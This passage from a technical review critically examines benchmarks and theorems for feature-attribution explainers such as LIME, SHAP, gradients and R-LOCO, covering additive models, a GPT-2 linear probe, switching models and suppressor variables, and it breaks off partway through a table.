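| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.319 | 0.363 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.359 |
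| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.003 | 0.188 |

This gold standard favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by construction, because both return a multiple of the weight vector for a logistic regression. They would score perfectly on any dataset, apart from rounding.

It doesn't favour gradient-based explainers in general, since gradient times input does about as badly as SHAP. Both do badly because they return contributions. On the credit data their scores are almost identical, which suggests they largely agree. SHAP's low score is therefore not evidence that it misdescribes the model.

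The perfect score for Integrated Gradients looks odd, because the standard formula also gives contributions. Most likely, the benchmark's software did not multiply by the feature's distance from its baseline and returned the average gradient instead.

LIME's high score probably also depends on its settings. By default, LIME bins tabular data and returns something close to contributions. If it fits the surrogate to the numerical values instead, it returns something close to weights, which is consistent with its results in OpenXAI. Two benchmarks of LIME can therefore measure different quantities.

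OpenXAI also includes a test that doesn't use the coefficients. It adds a little random noise to the features an explainer ranks highest and measures how much the predicted probability changes. On the credit data, the average change was 0.076 for LIME and the three explainers with perfect scores, 0.046 for gradient times input, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. Adding noise favours explainers that return weights, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiments, so these results don't provide independent support for the first group.

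### Forty tabular datasets

Rahnama and colleagues, in *Can local additive explanations explain linear additive models?* (2023), use contributions as the correct answer. They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on another 20. For both types of classifier, they explained the log odds. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so its log odds are also a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

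Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME and KernelSHAP, with 5,000 samples each, and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with the values from other rows of the data and averages the change in output. None of the three uses gradients. They measured accuracy as the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute contributions, and they expect an accurate explainer to reach about 0.7.

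On linear regression, KernelSHAP averaged 0.92, LIME 0.89 and LPI 0.68. All three did badly on the classifiers. The table also groups the results for each classification dataset by whether it contains categorical features, such as occupation.

| Model | Datasets | LIME | KernelSHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | All 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | All 20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
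| Logistic regression | 6 with only numerical features | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | All 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 with only numerical features | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people should not trust these explainers for high-stakes classification. They suggest that the explainers fail because LIME and SHAP fit linear surrogates to probabilities, and because the classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression. Neither reason explains the failure on logistic regression in this experiment. The explainers received the log odds, which are exactly linear, so the task was mathematically the same as explaining linear regression.

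The differences between datasets suggest that categorical features are responsible instead. On datasets with only numerical features, LIME recovered the logistic regressions' contributions almost as well as it did for linear regression. On datasets with categorical features, all three explainers were no better than chance. Rahnama and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell as the number of categorical features rose, but in their simulated data it fell only slightly for LIME and SHAP on logistic regression.

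The reference value explains part of the problem. The models represent a categorical feature as one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Suppose 30% of applicants rent, 50% own their home outright and 20% have a mortgage, with weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.2. For an applicant who rents, the contributions relative to zero are (1, 0, 0). SHAP returns the contributions relative to the average, which are (0.7, 0.25, −0.04). The two absent categories are tied in the gold standard, but SHAP ranks one above the other. With dozens of categories, such ties can make up most of the ranking.

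But this can't easily explain a correlation of zero, because the categories that apply should still tend to rank high in both lists. An earlier test suggests that the handling of categories also played a part. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, by the same first author, covers the same 20 classification datasets and reports much higher averages for logistic regression: 0.50 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.55 for LPI. LPI's results in the two papers are identical to three decimal places on the six numerical datasets but differ on the other 14, in one case falling from 0.74 to −0.04. The researchers probably changed how they encoded or scored categorical features.

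LPI's results on linear regression are also puzzling. LPI's published definition makes a feature's score in a linear model its weight times the difference between its average and its value. This equals the SHAP score for the same reference data except for the sign, which the test ignores. Yet SHAP scored 0.88 and LPI 0.14 on a red wine dataset. The gap could come from different reference data or details of the software, but not from the methods as defined.

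Even the ranking of the explainers on logistic regression depends on the similarity measure. LIME has the highest average by rank correlation, LPI by cosine similarity and SHAP by Euclidean similarity. Rescaling the features before training also changes the ranking, although it barely affects the models' accuracy. LIME comes first by rank correlation when each feature has a mean of zero, and SHAP comes first under two other scalings. This is a weakness of measuring contributions relative to zero. If age runs from 20 to 80 with an average of 45, zero represents age 45 under one scaling and age 20 under another, so the contribution of a 45-year-old's age is zero only under the first.

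These models can also be used to check tests that remove features and observe the output. On logistic regression, LPI had the best average when the researchers replaced the top-ranked features and measured the change in prediction, but LIME had the highest rank correlation with the contributions. The best explainer therefore depended on the kind of test, even for a model with a readable formula.

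The study's results support a narrower conclusion than the one it presents. LIME and SHAP usually rank contributions correctly in linear models of numerical features. With categorical features, the results depend so much on encoding and reference values that they provide little evidence about the explainers themselves.

### Additive models with curves and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer go beyond linear models to additive ones, in which the output is a sum of functions that each use one or a few features:

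F(x) = f₁(x_D₁) + … + f_m(x_D_m)

Here D_j is the set of features that the function f_j uses. The functions can be curved, and a function of several features can include interactions between them. The value of each term is its true contribution.

An explainer gives one score per feature, so it cannot match an interaction term directly. For F(x) = x₁ + 3x₂x₃, the test compares the score of x₁ with x₁, and the sum of the scores of x₂ and x₃ with 3x₂x₃. This is fair to explainers, but it doesn't check how they divide the interaction between the two features. If 3x₂x₃ equals 3, scores of 1.5 and 1.5 pass, and so do scores of 10 and −7.

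The test includes 2,000 randomly generated formulas, with up to 1,024 features, and models trained on real data. Some of the trained models are generalised additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve for each term, and the others are neural networks with the same additive structure. The table shows the average cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. This distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

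| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
| House prices, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
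| Small images of digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

Partial dependence fixes one feature at its actual value and averages the output over the data. MAPLE uses a random forest to find training examples similar to the input and fits a linear model to them.

SHAP's near-perfect results are as predictable as the gradient's in OpenXAI. In an additive model without interactions, a feature's exact SHAP score is its true contribution minus that contribution's average over the data. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so exact SHAP scores equal the gold standard.

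Adding back the average can also hide mistakes. Suppose two features have true contributions of 10.2 and 5.1, with averages of 10 and 5. The correct SHAP scores are 0.2 and 0.1. An explainer that returns −0.2 and −0.1 has both signs wrong. But adding the averages gives 9.8 and 4.9, which point in the same direction as the true contributions, so the cosine distance is zero.

LIME has the opposite problem because it returns slopes in this test, and the researchers multiply each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. Like gradient times input, this conversion works for a straight line through zero but not for a curve, so it may explain part of LIME's large errors on the GAMs.

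All the explainers made larger errors on the random formulas as the number of features and interactions rose. Carmichael and Scheirer see this as a warning about neural networks, which usually contain more interactions than these formulas. SHAP's errors, though, more likely grew because of approximation. Exact Shapley values for the features in an interaction add up to that term's contribution minus its average, so they would pass this test however many interactions the model had. KernelSHAP estimates these values from a sample of feature combinations and, in this test, a 100-point summary of the data.

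The results cover different formulas for different explainers, because some explainers failed to return an answer for some formulas. KernelSHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%. LIME typically failed because it changed a feature to a value where the formula was undefined. Its results seemed to improve with more features only because the formulas it succeeded on were the simpler ones.

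Carmichael and Scheirer also tested whether explainers that predict the model's output more accurately give more accurate feature contributions. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy varied from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven combinations of data and model. A surrogate with a high R² may therefore still give the wrong contributions, even for an additive model.

These experiments did not test sparsity. Every explainer scored all the features, and the penalty that KernelSHAP can use to select a few was turned off because it would have removed too many features. An explainer can therefore do well in these experiments even if its output needs a cut-off to be readable.

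### Probabilities and log odds

An explainer can give a logistic regression's features different scores depending on whether it receives the probability or the log odds. The plain gradient ranks the features the same way in both cases.

Among explainers that remove features, leave-one-out and Shapley values with a single baseline also preserve the order of the signed scores, because removing a feature with a larger positive contribution always lowers the probability more. But the order by absolute size can change, and most of the tests above use absolute size.

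Suppose the log odds are 3, a probability of 0.953. One feature contributes 1 and another −1.5, so the second has the larger effect on the log-odds scale. Removing the first lowers the probability by 0.072, to 0.881. Removing the second raises it by only 0.036, to 0.989, because the probability is already close to 1. The first feature therefore ranks higher on the probability scale.

A top-K list based on probabilities can leave out evidence against a confident prediction. Scores on the log-odds scale show how strong that evidence is.

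Using log odds also makes LIME's task on text much easier. Deleting a word changes the log odds by exactly that word's contribution, whatever other words remain. For a review with 200 different words, ordinary least squares could recover every contribution from 201 suitably varied copies, and words the model ignores would score zero. If LIME fits probabilities instead, its linear surrogate can't match the logistic curve, and the mismatch gives the ignored words small random scores, which are false positives that recall doesn't measure.

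The choice of scale seems to matter less for ranking explainers than the choice between weights and contributions as the gold standard. The gradient's rank correlation with the weights is 1 on either scale, but its rank correlation with the contributions would be much lower.

### A linear probe on a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tests attributions on a simple model that takes the internal state of a language model as input. The language model is GPT-2 Small, from 2019. A sparse autoencoder translates the activity in one of its layers into 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a logistic regression, called a linear probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from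 a film review is positive. The probe was 76% accurate.

On the linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave each feature the same score, which was the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Xie and Al-Moubayed used this difference in place of the raw input, and they rightly treat the agreement as a check on their software. To make the methods differ, they also trained a small neural network on 116 of the features. On that network, the rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

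They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how this affected the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well two sets of scores for the linear probe predicted the effects of increasing each of the 116 features.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions (SHAP and the two equivalent methods) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
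| Weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the 0.26 and the 0.41 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods identify causally important features.

That conclusion is sound, because methods that share a definition will agree whether or not the definition suits the question. But the attributions can describe the probe accurately despite the low correlations, and for a linear probe they are exact. The experiment deliberately measures effects on GPT-2 rather than on the probe, and GPT-2 may not use the features that the probe uses, which is a version of the blame problem.

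The averaging also puts contributions at a disadvantage in this comparison. The researchers averaged each feature's signed contribution over 2,000 sentences, using the mean of 100 other sentences as the reference. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the average difference from the mean should be close to zero, and its sign is mostly due to chance. A correlation near zero with the direction of the effect, such as the −0.05 here, is therefore expected even if each individual attribution is accurate.

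Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did, though still weakly. Among features active in a sentence, the average correlation with the signed effect of removing a feature was 0.14 for individual scores and −0.31 for averaged scores.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. In 100 cases they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the only word that carried sentiment. They tested whether the scores could pick out the features whose activity had changed, using a measure for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For added clauses, SHAP reached 0.79 and the probe's weights 0.61. For deleted words, SHAP reached only 0.52.

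They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Another possible reason is how a contribution is defined. When a word is deleted, a feature that responded to it may fall to zero and get the same small score it gets in every other sentence without that word. The score therefore can't distinguish a feature that the deletion turned off from one that was never active.

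## Models that use different features in different regions

A linear model applies one formula to every input, but many models don't. A decision tree tests different features on different branches, and a neural network whose hidden units switch on and off applies a different linear formula in each region of its inputs. A feature can therefore affect the prediction for one input but not for another. An explainer that uses inputs far from the one being explained may credit features that had no effect on the prediction.

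### A model with a switch

Amoukou and Brunel demonstrate the problem with a model of six features:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0

f(x) = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

The features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the model never uses x₅. It works like a pricing model that has one rule for flats and another for houses, with x₆ corresponding to the type of property.

Take the input x₁ = x₂ = 0.2, x₃ = x₄ = 0.8 and x₆ = −0.5. The output is 0.4, and no change to x₃ or x₄ would affect it. The Shapley values average each feature's effect over all orders of adding the features, while those not yet added vary at random:

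- **x₁ and x₂:** In half of the orders, x₆ comes before x₁. The first rule then applies, and adding x₁ raises the expected output by 0.2. In the other half, both rules are equally likely, so adding x₁ raises the expected output by only 0.1. The average is 0.15, and x₂ gets the same score.
- **x₃ and x₄:** If x₆ comes first, adding x₃ has no effect. Otherwise it raises the expected output by half of 0.8, or 0.4. The average is 0.2, and x₄ gets the same score.
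- **x₆:** Adding x₆ replaces the average of the two rules with the first rule. This adds half of x₁ and x₂ and removes half of x₃ and x₄, counting only features already added. Each of them comes before x₆ half the time, so the score is (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.8) / 4 = −0.3.

The scores add up to 0.4, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction of zero. But the two inactive features rank above the two active ones.

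In general, an active feature scores three-quarters of its value and an inactive one scores a quarter. An inactive feature therefore outranks an active one if its value is more than three times the active feature's value, which happens for one in six randomly drawn pairs. The table compares Shapley values with other explainers on the same input.

| Explainer | x₁ and x₂ (each) | x₃ and x₄ (each) | x₆ |
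|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Leave-one-out, averaging over the removed feature | 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, same baseline except x₆ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

The plain gradient is nonzero only for x₁ and x₂. It misses the switch, x₆, because the output is flat in x₆ on both sides of the jump. Yet raising x₆ from −0.5 to 0.1 would quadruple the output from 0.4 to 1.6, which is as large a change as x₁ or x₂ alone could produce.

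The Integrated Gradients scores depend on whether the line from the baseline to the input crosses the switch. When x₆ = 0.5 in the baseline, the second rule applies along the first half of the line, so most of the credit goes to the inactive features. The four scores add up to 1.0, although the output differs from the baseline's by only 0.4, because the method misses the drop of 0.6 at the switch.

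Leave-one-out is the only method in the table that gives non-zero scores to all three features that matter here and zero to the rest. Shapley values also give x₃ a non-zero score because some combinations remove it together with x₆, whereas leave-one-out removes only one feature at a time. But removing features together also lets Shapley values detect the two interchangeable smoke sensors in the fire alarm, which leave-one-out misses, so neither method is reliable for every model.

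The Shapley value of 0.2 for x₃ is reasonable as part of an explanation of how this prediction came to differ from the average one, because learning that x₃ is 0.8 raises the expected output for someone who doesn't yet know x₆. This kind of explanation is less useful to the owner of a flat who wants to know what its price depends on, because it may list the size of the garden.

### What the theorem supports

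Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for Shapley values in models that divide the input space into boxes and apply a separate linear rule in each. The formula requires the features to be independent. A feature's score is a sum with one term for each box, and the terms for boxes that don't contain the input can be nonzero.

More credit leaks when the other regions are more common. If the second rule of the switching model applied with probability q, active features would score (1 − q/2) times their value and inactive features q/2 times theirs. With q = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.95 and 0.05, so the leak is small. With q = 0.9, they are 0.55 and 0.45, so the scores barely show which rule is in use. Explanations are therefore least local for unusual cases, where a rare rule applies.

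The paper describes its result more broadly than this. It states that Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally, but it defines "globally irrelevant" to mean only that the feature doesn't help set the boundaries between boxes. By that definition x₃ is globally irrelevant, even though the model uses it for half of all inputs. If a feature has a coefficient of zero in every box and sets no boundary, as with x₅, every term in the formula is zero, so its Shapley value is zero too. The theorem shows that Shapley values credit features that are active in other boxes, but not that they credit features the model never uses.

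### The test over 50 runs

Amoukou and Brunel then tested how often explainers find the locally active features. If k features are active for an input, the score is the share of those k that appear in the explainer's top k. They ran the test 50 times on the switching model and on two more complicated ones. One has a single switch with three features on each side, and its formula includes a squared term and a square root. The other has two switches, each of which chooses between two products of features.

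The scoring leaves out the switches because a reader might reasonably count them as important too. In the table, LOCO is a global method that gives every input the same scores, and R-LOCO is the paper's regional version of it.

| Method | Switching model | Curved terms | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
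| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The figures for Shapley values are too low for the leak to explain. On the switching model, scores equal to three-quarters and one-quarter of each feature's value should find about 80% of the active features. The reported 41% matches a random draw from x₁ to x₅, even though the exact score of x₅ is always zero. On the other two models, the results are slightly below a random draw (0.33 and 0.50), although exact Shapley values should find more than half of the active features in both.

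The paper's appendix doesn't explain this gap. According to the appendix, Amoukou and Brunel used the exact explainer from the SHAP software, so sampling error in the choice of feature combinations isn't the cause. Including x₆ in the ranking by mistake wouldn't be enough to explain the gap either, because the expected share would be 0.47 even if x₆ had taken one of the top two places every time. The text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for Shapley values and LIME, but the highest figure in the table is 53%. Until someone explains the gap, the hand calculation is better evidence about the size of the leak than the experiment.

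LIME's result on the switching model is easier to explain. Its default neighbourhood for tabular data is so wide that x₆ is above zero in almost half of the altered copies, even after weighting. Active features therefore score just over half of what they would if their rules always applied, and inactive features score just under half. The ranking depends mostly on which features have values near the ends of their range, so a share close to 0.5 is expected. Amoukou and Brunel also found that halving the kernel width changed the sign of 20% of LIME's scores on German credit data.

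The experiment included no gradient-based explainer, an important omission because the plain gradient would have scored 1.00 throughout, ahead of R-LOCO. In all three models, it is zero for every inactive feature and almost never zero for an active one. The scoring also left out the switches, which would have hidden the gradient's main weakness. Leave-one-out would have scored 1.00 as well, because none of the models contains interchangeable features. The experiment gives good reason to be wary of LIME and Shapley values on models with switches, but it doesn't show that finding the active features requires a new method.

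### How R-LOCO works

R-LOCO stands for Regional Leave Out COvariates. It assigns each input to a group and uses the group's average feature importance as the explanation:

1. Train one predictor on all the features, and estimate how it would predict without each feature in turn.
2. For every data point, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives one importance score per feature.
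3. Group the data points with similar importance scores, even if their feature values are far apart.
4. Assign a new input to the nearest group and return that group's average scores.

On the switching model with squared error, removing x₁ or x₂ from an input with x₆ ≤ 0 adds an error of x₁² or x₂² respectively, which averages 1/3. Removing x₃, x₄ or x₅ adds nothing, and removing x₆ adds 1/3 on average. The ideal scores are therefore (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) when x₆ ≤ 0 and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) when x₆ > 0. Unlike the gradient, they give the switch x₆ a nonzero score.

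Grouping by feature values found 89% of the active features on the switching model, and grouping by importance worked better. The first split in a decision tree trained to predict the R-LOCO groups was on whether x₆ was above zero, so a reader could recover the rule that separates the regions.

The result is less local than an ordinary attribution. Every input in a group gets the same scores, so x₁ and x₂ tie even if x₁ is 0.01 and x₂ is 0.9. The scores also have no sign. Amoukou and Brunel give the example f(x) = x₂ × sign(x₁), where the output rises with x₂ when x₁ is positive and falls with x₂ when x₁ is negative. Removing either feature adds the same squared error in both regions, so the method can't separate them. They propose also recording the signed change in the prediction, which solves the problem in this case.

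If a group includes points from another region, some credit goes to the features used in that region, in proportion to those points' share of the group. The score dropped to 0.67 on the interaction model, but was 0.94 when the method was given the true regions, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from grouping.

R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so someone who can't run the model can still use it. But this also means that its scores describe predictors trained to imitate the model, and those predictors may differ from the model in the way the blame problem describes.

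Real data has no gold set of important features, so Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO did best on diabetes data. On Californian house prices it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that. The test probably favours R-LOCO because it resembles R-LOCO's definition of importance, which is the increase in error without a feature.

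### The impossibility theorems

The leak in the switching model is an example of a more general problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, a user who sees SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores can do no better than guess whether, for example, a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The theorem relies on both methods being complete, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning that their scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores for each model.

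Two models with one feature are enough to show why. Let

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the score to be 1 in both cases. But the slope at the input is 1 for f and −1 for g. A small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, and nothing in the score distinguishes them.

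Suppose the user answers "it would rise" with probability r after seeing a score of 1. The answer is right with probability r if the model is f, and with probability 1 − r if it is g. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any r, as they would for a user who ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin.

Completeness fixes the score when a model has only one feature, and linearity extends the argument to many. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear explainer's scores for the whole model are the sums of its scores for the parts. Replacing one part with another that has the same score but bends the other way would therefore leave the attribution unchanged. The argument requires a class of models that contains both versions. Neural networks meet this requirement, but linear models don't, because a straight line can't have one slope near the input and another further away.

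The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. For f and g it returns 1 and −1, which is correct for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for such changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients remain unreliable however small the change. The gradient loses this advantage for larger changes. In the switching model, the gradient with respect to x₆ is zero, yet increasing x₆ by 0.6 changes the output by 1.2.

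The theorem is a worst-case result. Any rule the user adopts will fail on some pair of models, but a developer's actual model may not be one of them. SHAP scores could be informative about most of the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, so the problem isn't confined to pairs of models chosen to mislead. Still, neither result establishes how often a user would be wrong on a particular dataset.

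Running the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, takes only 30 runs for the switching model with five values of each feature. The output doesn't change with x₃, x₄ or x₅, changes steadily with x₁ and x₂, and jumps when x₆ passes zero. Exact Shapley values require 64 combinations of features, each averaged over a sample of background data, and still rank x₃ above x₁. The direct approach takes many more runs if the user wants to know about several features changing together. It also requires a specific question, because a user who only wants to know "why" has no list of changes to try.

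### When a local explanation is informative

The impossibility theorems apply to complete and linear explainers. Günther and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty extends to gradients. They set out to prove an informal conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author, had earlier called this a strong gut feeling in a talk described in *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023).

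The definition starts from what a user knows before seeing the explanation. Let F be the set of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The user then learns the prediction f(x₀) and afterwards the explanation E(f, x₀). This gives two smaller sets:

F_predict = the models in F with the same prediction at x₀

F_explain = the models in F_predict with the same explanation at x₀

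The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here the n points xᵢ come from the data distribution, and each label σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An informative explanation rules out enough models to make random labels harder to fit.

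For linear models, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole formula, so F_explain contains a single model. But suppose F contains every differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. None of the n points will be exactly at x₀, so we can bend the function in F_predict that best fits the random labels in a tiny area around x₀ until its gradient matches the explanation, without changing its value at any of the n points. F_explain therefore fits random labels as well as F_predict does, and the gradient is uninformative.

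The gradient is informative only if we limit how fast the slope can change, not just how steep the function can be. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, using the gradient to predict the output after a step of length h gives an error of at most βh²/2. With β = 2 and a step of 0.1, the error is at most 0.01.

SHAP uses a much larger part of the input space, but it fails for a similar reason. The scores at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a random point almost never shares an exact value with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each random point in its own tiny leaf and fit any label there without changing the outputs that determine the SHAP scores.

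Günther and colleagues prove the same for additive models whose component functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. In an additive model, exact SHAP scores equal each feature's contribution minus its average, a property that Carmichael and Scheirer's test relied on. These scores are exactly right but still uninformative by this definition, because a feature's contribution at 0.2 reveals nothing about its contribution at 0.21. The definition measures how much one explanation reveals about the model's outputs at other inputs, not whether the explanation is accurate.

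An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but gives the user nothing new. Günther and colleagues use this example to argue that faithfulness alone is too weak a requirement.

### Replies to the negative results

One objection is that a local explanation only has to give reasons for one decision, so someone refused a loan doesn't need to reconstruct the bank's model. Günther and colleagues reply that nobody can judge an explanation algorithm formally by looking at each explanation in isolation, and that these algorithms already probe the model at other inputs. This is a reasonable defence of their evaluation method, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an exact contribution is a true statement about one decision even if we can't infer anything from it about the next applicant. The reply is more persuasive if the applicant wants to act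 on the explanation, because any action changes the input.

The set of possible models is also open to dispute. Training a network doesn't involve choosing from all differentiable functions, and it may favour models smoother than most of these. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers with low curvature can be highly accurate, so "simple" in their sense can include quite capable models. They also acknowledge that their definition determines only whether an explanation carries information, not how much. A user can't tell from the theorem which value of β is small enough.

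Others object to treating such results as a reason to stop using explainers. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls this attitude "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many of the criticisms, including that SHAP lacks an agreed definition of a perfect attribution, but treats them mostly as guidance for research. This is persuasive for a developer looking for bugs, who can check a suspicious score by running the model again, but less so for an applicant who receives a single list of reasons and can't check any of them.

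Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explanations of scientific models can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that these hypotheses need outside evidence even if the model is reliable and the explanation is faithful. Madsen and colleagues likewise accept that explaining a finished model can succeed in principle. But they object that standard training does nothing to guarantee it, so they build models with explanations in mind.

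Some researchers have tried to fix the explanation methods instead. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps the Shapley formula but changes the function that assigns a value to each combination of features. For the switching model, a simpler change is to restrict the background data to inputs with x₆ ≤ 0. The Shapley values then become 0.2 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for every other feature. This removes the leak, but it also hides the switch, because x₆ no longer crosses the threshold. The regional approach of Herbinger and colleagues hides the switch too, unless the explanation includes a description of the region it covers.

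*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* defines a local explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple model that is supposed to match the original within that region. The explanation can be trustworthy only if the match is good. For the switching model, the rule "x₁ + x₂" would match perfectly in the region "x₆ ≤ 0". The gradient finds x₁ and x₂ but misses x₆, which this explanation includes in its region. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* also looks first for neighbourhoods where the model's behaviour is stable, then measures importance across all the linear models that perform nearly as well there.

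Günther and colleagues prove that adding this kind of guarantee can make a gradient informative. The developer states the gradient, a radius r and a limit on how fast the gradient can change within that radius. For the switching model's example input, the gradient stays the same for all inputs less than 0.5 away, the distance to the switch. The reader would then know not to rely on the gradient for larger changes, but wouldn't know that x₆ is the reason.

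Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act unless there is a guarantee of this kind or evidence that the model is simple. The guarantee also has to be true, and an applicant who sees one prediction and one explanation cannot check that, because they cannot test what the model does elsewhere in the region. The developer or an auditor with access to the model would have to check it.

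## Features the model uses that carry no information about the outcome

Suppose one microphone records a speaker's voice plus traffic noise, and another records only the traffic. A model has to estimate the voice, s, from the two recordings:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

The best linear model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the noise and recovers the voice exactly. The second recording, x₂, contains none of the voice and is useless on its own, but its weight is equal in magnitude to that of x₁.

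Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition: a suppressor has zero correlation with the outcome but improves the fit of a regression. In a regression on two features, the standardised weight of x₂ is

β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂ r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²)

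where r_y1 and r_y2 are the features' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Even if r_y2 is zero, the weight is non-zero whenever x₁ correlates with both the outcome and x₂. If the voice and the traffic are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, x₁ alone explains half of the variance in the voice and x₂ alone explains none. Together they explain all of it.

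A locally faithful attribution has to give x₂ a nonzero score, because raising x₂ by one unit lowers the output by one unit. But that score will mislead a reader looking for informative features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker. A clinician who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

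Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. Heavier traffic raises both recordings equally and leaves the output unchanged. However, most explainers alter one input while holding the other fixed, and editing only the second recording, x₂, does change the output.

### Which explainers credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that common explainers give on a similar problem. The outcome is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x₁ is the outcome plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

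w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

If the noise terms are uncorrelated, x₂ has a weight of zero and the problem does not arise. Otherwise the classifier needs x₂, and most of the explainers give it a non-zero score.

The table applies the same definitions to the microphones at the input (3, 2), where the output is 1. Both features average zero.

| Explainer | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
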